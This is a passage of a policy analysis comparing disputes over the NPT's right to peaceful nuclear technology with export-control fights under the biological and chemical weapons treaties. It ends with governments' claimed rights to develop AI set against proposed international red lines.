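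Supporters answer that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer conditions. Neither has done so in years of nuclear co-operation with the kingdom, and Russia's state company, Rosatom, prefers customers who buy fuel for the lifetime of a reactor. But if the United States departs from the criteria first, it will have trouble objecting when another supplier does the same for a friendly country.

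### South Korea's request

South Korea has the additional protocol in force and 26 power reactors, while Saudi Arabia has neither. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States, South Korea can enrich American uranium to below 20% if a joint high-level commission agrees. In a 1992 declaration, North and South Korea had both promised not to have enrichment plants, but North Korea later broke that promise.

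The United States long opposed a South Korean enrichment plant, but Trump reversed that position in November 2025. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal negotiations on this and other agreements between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung opened in June 2026. In September, Edaily (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to deepen co-operation on enrichment. By late October the talks were struggling, partly because of an unrelated dispute about the retailer Coupang. An American official quoted in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026) said only that enrichment needed "additional discussions". Newspim (2026) reported expectations that the Democrats' victory in November would make American consent harder to get.

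The Korea Times' *[ED] US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) contrasts this with Washington's treatment of Saudi Arabia. The complaint is partly unfair, since neither country has final consent to enrich. But South Korea has accepted stricter inspections and has far more use for the fuel, while only Saudi Arabia has a prospect of receiving American enrichment technology. That difference is hard to explain if Washington is applying a consistent standard based on proliferation risk or civilian need.

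### Fuel in exchange for renunciation

In his 2004 speech proposing the export ban, Bush also offered reliable fuel at a reasonable price to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Goodman reports that some governments suspected he was trying to take away their right to fuel-cycle technology. They also objected that the offer would make the division between countries with and without plants permanent, and that governments worried about depending on foreign suppliers would have to trust those same suppliers' promises. Uranium exporters such as South Africa and Canada had another reason to keep the option of enrichment open, because they might one day earn more from enriched uranium than from raw ore.

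Fuel banks were meant to make the promise more credible by setting uranium aside for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. Russia has kept a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, since 2010, and the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019. The IAEA Board approved the Kazakhstan bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, but only after its sponsors had dropped any demand that states give up enrichment. Under the Board's decision, a state that uses the bank keeps its right to develop its own fuel production. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa still abstained.

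The IAEA's fuel bank holds up to 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. That could help a small customer through a dispute with a supplier, but it could not replace a major supplier for a country the size of South Korea. A state also cannot use the bank while the IAEA's Board is considering a problem with that state's safeguards record, which rules out Iran.

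No country appears to have drawn on either reserve or to have given up enrichment because of them. The Emirates promised to forgo enrichment before the Board approved the IAEA bank. The banks may still have reassured countries that never drew on them. But *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2010) explains that their effect was always likely to be small, because they address the fear of losing supplies but not the desire for profit, national prestige or the ability to build a bomb quickly.

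Yudin, then a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, proposed that all states, including the nuclear powers, place enrichment under multilateral ownership and control. That would remove the discrimination, since no country could keep a purely national plant. It would also require the United States, Russia and China to accept the limits they ask of others, and none of them has offered to.

### The complaint about Article IV

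Many developing countries argue that these controls breach Article IV, because the treaty does not distinguish "sensitive" peaceful technology from other kinds. They also object that a group of exporters wrote the rules without them. The NSG strengthened this complaint in 2008, when it exempted India from its usual demand for safeguards on all nuclear activities. India had tested weapons and never joined the NPT, yet it gained access to reactors and fuel that treaty members could buy only by accepting full inspections.

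Goodman replies that there is little evidence the controls have denied developing countries the benefits of nuclear technology. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. American consumer prices rose about ninefold in that time, so real spending grew roughly sevenfold. Goodman calculates that the increase is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership would explain, and that it also outpaced the world economy by about half. Over the same period, nuclear power spread from six countries to 31.

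These figures are evidence against the broadest complaint, that export controls have stifled peaceful nuclear co-operation, but they do not show how much faster co-operation might have grown without the controls. The sums are also modest, about a million dollars a year for each of the roughly 150 countries that receive assistance. The money pays for things like cancer treatment and pest control, so a government that wants centrifuges can accept all the figures and still say that suppliers withhold the one technology it asked for.

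### How many countries enrich uranium?

In 1970 only the five nuclear-weapon states had enrichment plants. Thirteen countries have working plants today, counting Argentina, whose small plant has run only intermittently. The count excludes laboratory experiments and Israel, which may have enriched uranium in secret.

| When enrichment began | Countries | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 1970 | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), United Kingdom, France, China | All enriching |
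| 1970s | Netherlands, South Africa, Japan | South Africa closed its plants by 1995 |
| 1980s | Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, West Germany, India | All enriching |
| Since 1990 | Iran, North Korea | Iran's enrichment stopped after the strikes of June 2025 |

The dates are approximate, because several of these programmes began in secret and West Germany was a partner in a joint centrifuge project before it opened a plant at home. About thirteen countries were already on the list by 1990. Since then, North Korea has in effect replaced South Africa, and Iran has been added and, for now, removed.

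The dispute over Article IV has had little to do with most of these decisions. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined only after they had learned to enrich. Five non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty now have working enrichment plants: Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil and Argentina.

Enrichment has probably spread slowly mainly because fuel is cheap to buy. One large reactor needs 144,000 separative work units each year. At $200 per unit, close to the price in 2025, a utility would pay about $29 million, a small part of the value of the reactor's electricity. That is too little to justify creating a centrifuge industry for one or two reactors. Of the 31 countries with nuclear power, 19 have no enrichment plant, and most of those 19 never seriously tried to build one.

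But cost cannot stop a determined government, since even inefficient enrichment adds little to the price of electricity. Fuel supply has also become less secure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and American law will soon end imports of Russian fuel. The United States has invested about $3 billion in new enrichment capacity, partly to give foreign customers an alternative.

Export controls have mattered more for the few countries that tried to enrich uranium, though with mixed results. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil an enrichment process, which never worked commercially, and the Brazilian navy then developed centrifuges in secret. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied designs while working in the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Controls failed to prevent those sales, but buying on the black market was slow and unreliable, and Libya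 had not built a working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Countries with strong engineering industries had less need for imports, so the controls were most effective against countries least able to build centrifuges themselves.

South Korea could probably build an enrichment plant without help, and its reactors would use the output. It holds back more because of its alliance and nuclear trade with the United States than because of price or a lack of skill. Many other countries may also think a responsible government avoids enrichment, but it is hard to find one that gave up a profitable plant for that reason. The Emirates' renunciation is the clearest example of such a norm, but the country made sure it could reopen the question if a neighbour got a better deal. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the Emirates' response will be a good test of whether its restraint depends on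 that of others.

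## Do other treaties and UN resolutions contain the same dispute?

Two other treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, each ban a class of weapons while protecting civilian use of the underlying technology. Their parties have argued about export controls for decades, much as NPT parties have. Since 2021 the UN General Assembly has extended the argument to technology in general.

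### Three clauses compared

Article X of the BWC follows the second paragraph of the NPT's Article IV almost word for word. The parties promise to facilitate, and have a right to take part in, the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the convention.

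Article X of the BWC has no counterpart to the first paragraph of the NPT's Article IV, which refers to an "inalienable right" to research, production and use. The BWC hardly needs one, because it bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. For example, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine without relying on a separate right.

Article XI of the CWC offers more than either of the older clauses. It gives the parties a right to develop, produce, acquire, use and trade chemicals, subject to the rest of the convention. The parties also promise not to keep trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with their obligations under the convention.

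| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state may do itself | Research, production and use of nuclear energy | No list of activities; the ban leaves peaceful work alone | Develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use chemicals |
| What it may expect from others | "Fullest possible exchange" | "Fullest possible exchange" | "Fullest possible exchange", and no incompatible trade restrictions |
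| Where the ban begins | "Manufacture" of an explosive device, without a definition | Types and quantities with no peaceful justification | A similar test, plus lists of chemicals with quantity limits |
| Who can interpret it for all parties | Review conference, by consensus | Review conference, by consensus in practice | Annual conference, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails |

A background paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024) concludes that none of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology, and that all of them set requirements for the importing state. The BWC leaves the most room for disagreement. It has no inspectors and only a small support office, so each party decides for itself what Article X requires and what counts as compliance, according to *BWC Article X* (2025).

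### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients openly from Western companies. Australia invited other exporting countries to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985 to align their licensing rules. This became a series of meetings known as the Australia Group, which now has 43 participants, including the European Union. Its control lists cover chemical ingredients, germs, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it works by consensus and its rules are not legally binding.

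The group was formed in response to attacks on Iranians, yet Iran became one of its most persistent critics. Iran and other developing states argue that a country that joins the treaties and obeys them should be able to buy whatever any other party can. They also object that exporters wrote the lists without them.

Suppliers reply that both treaties forbid them to help anyone make the banned weapons, and that a government cannot comply without checking what its companies sell. They conclude that export licences are compatible with the treaties.

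Hydrogen fluoride is a good example of the disagreement. Manufacturers use it to make refrigerants and petrol, but it is also an ingredient of sarin. It is not on the CWC's lists, but members of the Australia Group still require a licence to export it, even to a CWC party with a clean record.

The two sides came closest to a settlement in August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia's ambassador said on behalf of the Australia Group that members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties in full compliance with the convention. The statement helped persuade developing states to accept the treaty. The group has kept its controls on chemicals, and critics have cited the pledge ever since. Members can answer that they made it only to states in full compliance, but nobody specified who would decide which states complied.

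### The biological weapons talks

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that a large Soviet weapons programme went undetected under the BWC until defectors exposed it. From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories.

The negotiators' mandate also covered Article X, so developing states could make agreement on inspections conditional on agreement on trade. Some wanted a procedure for contesting refused exports, and some wanted to end the Australia Group's controls on trade between the treaty's parties. Western suppliers resisted both demands. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise that would have created a committee on co-operation and left the Australia Group in place.

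The United States rejected his text on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Washington objected mainly that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. The quarrel over the Australia Group had made the negotiations longer and harder, but the American objections to inspections would probably have ended them anyway.

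The parties did not seriously return to the subject until their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Co-operation under Article X is the first of the seven topics in the group's mandate, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the conference's decision to develop a permanent mechanism to support that co-operation. A second mechanism would review scientific developments. Governments that mainly want scientific review or verification therefore again need the consent of governments that mainly want assistance.

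The working group made modest progress in February 2026 and came close to agreement in August. By then delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, 93.5% of the draft text, according to Richard Guthrie's report *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). India and Norway led informal talks on "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions and trade restrictions that governments adopt without the UN. They got agreement on a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers by rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said.

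Those conferences had agreed that parties should not use the ban on assisting weapons programmes to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the convention. But a supplier still has to judge whether the buyer's purpose is consistent with it. Like NPT conference documents, the new paragraph avoids the disagreement by repeating words that both sides already accept.

Delegates did not agree on one of its sub-paragraphs or on a trust fund for Article X assistance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. The working group's last session before its mandate expires runs from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026).

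Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have wondered whether a different forum would be more useful. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance assistance against scientific review. But many developing countries would probably have less reason to take part.

### What the chemical treaty does differently

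The CWC also relies on a test of purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, so that the parties would not have to argue about every chemical from scratch.

| Schedule | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | At most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
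| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and one step away from mustard gas | Plants declare it above one tonne a year and are open to inspection above ten |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Plants declare it above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200 |

The closest nuclear equivalent is the 2015 deal with Iran, which also set quantities, but only for one country and for limited periods.

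The CWC also has a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It has its own inspectors, an Executive Council of 41 states and an annual conference of all 193 parties. In 2019 the conference added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, a year after Russian operatives used one in an attack in England.

In December 2021 the conference went further and interpreted one of the treaty's permitted purposes. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed over whether that included spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. The conference decided by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, that it did not. Russia, whose forces had used an aerosol of this kind against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre in 2002, voted against. The outvoted states can deny that the decision changed their obligations,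 but everyone else now has an official answer. NPT parties have no comparable way to decide whether a disputed activity is peaceful.

Under Article XIV of the CWC, parties that disagree about what the treaty means must negotiate, and they can go to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The conference or the Executive Council can also request an advisory opinion from the court, with the General Assembly's authorisation. No state appears to have used the article to challenge the Australia Group.

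These features have largely settled what a state may do on its own territory. Governments do not argue about whether a country may make phosgene, though they do accuse each other of hiding chemical weapons. The treaty has also settled some questions of trade. It bans transfers of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to countries that have not joined, so a buyer can remove that obstacle by joining.

The comparison with enrichment has limits. Sarin is easy to restrict because almost nobody needs it, while power reactors need enriched uranium by the tonne. The CWC also bans chemical weapons for all its members, whereas the NPT divides its members into two classes. Thiodiglycol is a better comparison because it has ordinary uses but is close to a weapon. The CWC requires declarations and inspections for it instead of banning it.

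The treaty did much less to settle the dispute over export controls. Developing countries still call for a plan of action to implement Article XI in full, and they may have enough votes to force a decision. The Australia Group includes 42 of the OPCW's 193 members, and the 151 outside it make up well over two-thirds. The conference has never ruled against the group's controls, probably because those 151 disagree among themselves.

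### The General Assembly resolutions

In 2021 China took the complaint to the General Assembly in a draft resolution, its first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to Minlu Zhang's *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (2021). The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Later versions won 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024. The Assembly adopted a fourth version on 3 December 2026, by what China's foreign ministry called a high vote. Xinhua reports that the ministry's spokesman linked the resolution to the rapid development of technologies such as artificial intelligence and condemned the abuse of export controls.

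In its 2022 and 2024 resolutions, the Assembly recognises that every state has an "inalienable right" to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This wording combines the two paragraphs of the NPT's Article IV and broadens both. In the NPT, "inalienable" describes the right to develop nuclear energy, not the right to take part in exchange. The NPT also limits both rights to its parties and to nuclear technology, while the resolutions don't specify a treaty that a state must join or a field of technology. They do add that states should not abuse the right for proliferation. Their main request, that states not maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, closely follows Article XI of the CWC.

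China sharpened some parts of the text in 2024 and softened others. The Assembly had earlier noted that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". It now called them "increasing", extended the complaint to exports to any member state, and condemned "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". But it dropped a demand that export control groups be open to every state. It also asked those groups to avoid "undue" restrictions on what developing countries need, whereas in 2022 it had asked them to impose none.

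The paragraph containing the sharper complaint had less support than the resolution as a whole. In a separate vote in November 2024, delegates kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2024).

Governments have given opposite accounts of what the resolutions mean for export controls, and the word "undue" allows both. Singapore voted in favour and called the text compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021). New Zealand voted against the 2024 version because it thought the text would undermine those arrangements, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *United Nations General Assembly*.

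Western governments also say there is no evidence that export controls measurably harm development. They cite studies finding that countries that adopt controls take a larger part in high-technology trade. This is weak evidence because countries with a lot of such trade have more reason to adopt controls. Some of these governments also say China is really objecting to American restrictions on advanced computer chips. SIPRI reports that many states share this suspicion. But it also reports that US officials have spoken of using export controls to stay ahead of other countries, which supports part of China's complaint.

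The votes only partly follow the split between suppliers and recipients. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024, after chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while Argentina switched from abstaining to voting against. India and Mexico, both members of the Australia Group, abstained each time from 2021 to 2024. Many states that support the resolutions have also adopted the exporters' control lists in their own laws.

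General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so they do not change the treaties. The 2021 resolution also could not count as an agreement among all the NPT's parties about what Article IV means, because 53 states voted against it. SIPRI found few signs that such resolutions had affected the export control groups' work, although the resolutions might make other countries less willing to adopt the groups' lists.

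### Wording, interpreter or supply?

The word "inalienable" cannot be the main cause of the dispute over exports, because the same dispute arose under the BWC, whose text does not use the word. More precise wording does, however, help settle what a state may make for itself. The CWC's schedules do this for most of the chemicals that matter, but the NPT has nothing similar for enrichment.

CWC parties have a conference that can vote and a route to the International Court of Justice, but they have used neither to decide whether the Australia Group's export controls are lawful. The lack of a body to interpret the treaty therefore does not explain the dispute over exports well either. The 2021 vote on law enforcement suggests that such a body can be useful when most members already agree on the answer.

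The gap between suppliers and recipients best explains why the dispute recurs. It exists under all three treaties and in the General Assembly, where governments are not applying any one treaty. Suppliers want to choose who gets their technology, while recipients want that choice limited by rules they helped to write. The gap explains less about Iran, which already knows how to build centrifuges and wants other governments to stop obstructing that work. For Iran, the NPT's lack of agreed limits on enrichment matters more than any supplier's refusal to sell.

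## Do governments claim a right to develop AI against proposed red lines?

Governments claim a right to develop artificial intelligence (AI), but they mostly invoke it against export controls and unequal access. Campaigners and some officials have proposed red lines, which are agreed prohibitions on AI that they consider unacceptable whatever its benefits. The United States resists such limits most openly, but without claiming a right to develop AI.

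### What governments have claimed

China's General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses cover technology in general, but in October 2023 China made a claim specific to AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) states that all countries should have equal rights in AI, whatever their size or political system. It also objects to groups of states that obstruct others and asks countries to share their knowledge of AI.

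China took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), and the Assembly adopted China's text without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is worded more softly than China's initiative. It replaces "equal rights" with "equal opportunities", and the complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" with a concern about actions inconsistent with international law. No state asked for a vote, so the text is a fair guide to what the United States and other suppliers could tolerate.

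BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In a July 2025 statement, its leaders again used the language of rights, claiming a right to AI for every country. They also called for access to "critical components", which presumably include computer chips.

The table sorts the wording of these texts into Hohfeld's liberties and claim-rights, and divides the claim-rights into claims to non-interference and claims to assistance.

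| Text | Words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Liberty |
| China, 2023 | Opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" | Non-interference |
| China, 2023 | "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" | Assistance |
| General Assembly, 2024 | "equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment, decommissioning and use" | A shared aim, not a right |
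| General Assembly, 2024 | "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms" | Assistance, if the supplier agrees |
| BRICS, 2025 | "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI" | Liberty |
| BRICS, 2025 | "facilitate access to AI technology and critical components" | Assistance |
| BRICS, 2025 | "establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions" | Liberty to regulate |

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that took note of a charter on spreading access to AI resources. The charter is voluntary and non-binding, so it encourages assistance but gives no one a right to it.

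None of these texts is a treaty. They add little to states' liberty to develop civilian AI, which already exists because no treaty forbids it. They also cannot create either kind of claim-right, because a declaration by governments that want chips cannot oblige another government to sell them any.

Governments agreed on the right to nuclear energy and the ban on nuclear weapons in the same treaty, and made the right conditional on obeying the ban. They are claiming a right to AI before any general ban exists, so this right has no comparable condition. But the claims have limits. The BRICS statement and the 2024 resolution cover only non-military AI, and China's initiative includes a demand that AI "always remains under human control".

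### Chip controls

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced chips to China, because of their military uses. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can block sales from Taiwan as well as its own exports.

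The controls have changed several times since then. The United States tightened them on 17 October 2023, the day before President Xi Jinping announced China's AI initiative. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies. President Trump cancelled it in May, before companies had to comply. That December he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been selling there.

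By July 2026 the United States was tightening its controls on chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The United States has also rewarded friendly countries with easier access. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links to a report that the United Arab Emirates got chips more easily after supporting the United States in the war with Iran. A country's access to the best chips therefore depends heavily on its relations with Washington.

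China objects to this. In December 2024 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". He argued that such barriers undermine every country's right to use new technologies on an equal footing, as China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports. In September 2026 he told the Council that countries have the right to choose their own AI technology, products and services, and condemned exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides. According to Xinhua, he also said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

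A US refusal to sell chips does not infringe a liberty to develop AI, because China remains free to design and make its own. China has a better argument against the US rules on chips made in foreign factories, because stopping a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one obstructs a sale between two other parties, which goes further than declining to sell. But China would still need a rule that forbids this, and its own declaration is not such a rule.

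Trade law gives China a firmer basis for challenging the US chip controls than a right to AI does. In December 2022 China challenged them at the World Trade Organization, and the United States replied that trade judges should not review questions of national security. China has also used similar controls itself. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need its permission for export, though it suspended the rule the next month.

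Many developing countries, unlike China, lack digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills, a lack that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution calls "a fundamental challenge" for them. If the United States dropped its chip controls, China could buy hundreds of thousands of processors, but a country with unreliable electricity and few engineers would gain much less. It would benefit more from money, training and free access to models. The resolution encourages this help but does not require anyone to provide it.

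China and the United States are offering these countries rival forms of access. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which has promised to promote co-operation and global governance. MITSMR Middle East lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States proposes partnerships among free-market economies. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington in June that countries should seek "innovation sovereignty" instead of building the whole supply chain at home. A country that followed this advice would still depend on its partners for chips.

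### The red lines on offer

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, and two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but they give examples of both uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems that could be prohibited.

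The division is not strict. One of the behaviour examples would forbid governments and companies to deploy AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, so a laboratory could still build such a system without deploying it. Two others would forbid development, one of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and the other of systems that nobody could immediately shut down after losing control of them.

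The wording on self-improvement is also ambiguous. It might ban any system with the ability to improve itself without permission, or it might allow a company to build such a system as long as someone at the company authorises each improvement. The difference is large for a company that wants AI to do most of its research.

Other proposals would ban the most advanced AI outright. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would forbid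 training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Common estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at about twenty times that limit. The limit is the nearest AI equivalent to a numerical cap on uranium enrichment, and it would stop civilian development by both companies and governments.

Industry leaders have asked for less. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council in September 2026 that governments should start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be able to verify each other's commitments. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have already given up the weapons themselves, so such a ban would require them to give up little more.

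On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
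- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail concerns the behaviour of AI systems, the next two put duties on developers, and the last mainly concerns use. None explicitly bans development. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, but he did not propose to forbid such self-improvement. Taken strictly, his principle that humans must always retain control would rule out building any system that they could not control, so the compact could still limit development, depending on wording that governments have yet to negotiate.

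| Proposal | What it bars | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI control over nuclear launches | Use | The American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in 2024 |
| No lethal weapons without meaningful human control | Use | No treaty |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Use | A non-binding UNESCO recommendation since 2021 |
| No AI for developing biological weapons | Use | No separate AI agreement; an existing treaty bans the weapons |
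| No deployment of AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | No agreement |
| No self-copying or self-improving AI without authorisation | Development and deployment | No agreement |
| No AI that people cannot shut down at once | Development | No agreement |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Development | No agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Behaviour and use, with duties on developers | Britain has announced it for its 2027 G20 presidency |

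### What became of the 2026 target

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the India summit in February 2026. It also wanted a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to list red lines in an outcome document when it met in Geneva in July. By the middle of the year, the campaign reported six workshops and contact with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no agreement between governments. Participants in every workshop named the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. This is mild evidence that governments could agree on which risks to worry about, though the campaign chose whom to invite.

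The organisers' plan was also more modest than their demand. They asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps they suggested for that date were a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, either of which would have left the agreement itself for later.

UN officials have taken up parts of the campaign. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 24 November António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced AI and to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). With five weeks of the year left, governments had not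 reached the agreement the campaign had demanded.

The clearest diplomatic result was a much narrower deal on AI incidents, which the United States and China made in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) contrasts this deal with the slower work of the UN. Such a deal can help governments respond when an AI system goes wrong, but it does not forbid anyone to build that system.

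### Who opposes international limits

The American objection goes beyond any single red line. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched its dialogue on AI governance, the United States came out against all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A year later President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then told the Security Council that the United States rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence and saw no grounds for a pause. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to make their own rules.

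Russia's representative took a similar position at the same meeting, saying that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on the controls, according to Xinhua. This is close to the BRICS claim that countries may set their own regulations. It is also the claim that a government could most easily use against a red line, because an international prohibition has little effect if each government can decide what it covers.

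China claims a right to develop AI more often than either of them, but it is more open to international rules. It does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). When the UN launched its dialogue in 2025, China's deputy foreign minister called it "a significant step forward in global AI governance", in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). But the UN framework does not yet contain any limits, so China's support for it is weak evidence that China would accept them. China's 2023 initiative also calls for decisions by consensus, which would let China block any limit it disliked.

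The positions are almost the reverse of those in the nuclear dispute, where the United States wanted restrictions and Iran claimed a right to enrich uranium. On AI, the United States is the one resisting restrictions. One reason is that no AI treaty binds it, so it can reject a red line by declining to sign, whereas Iran joined the NPT and needs an argument from the treaty's text when other governments cite it against Iran's centrifuges. The other reason is that American companies build the strongest AI models and would have the most to lose from a limit on development.

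### Where rights and red lines conflict

The United States and China have been in conflict over chips for several years. American controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and China responds with claims about equal rights and discrimination. The conflict over global limits is instead between governments and campaigners who want common rules and the American government, which refuses them.

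A conflict between a claimed right to develop AI and a particular red line is still a prediction. China's statements and the BRICS declaration do not call any proposed red line a violation of that right, and many red lines would barely restrict it. The BRICS leaders limited their claim to non-military AI, so it does not support letting AI control nuclear launches. A right to benefit from AI also would not plausibly include using it to make a biological weapon.

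Bans on development are more likely to cause disputes, because they would stop civilian work. The BRICS leaders called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. But they also wanted AGI research to help accelerate growth, especially in developing countries, and worried that a few actors would control the technology. They evidently expected the research to continue, and a ban on superintelligence could block part of it.

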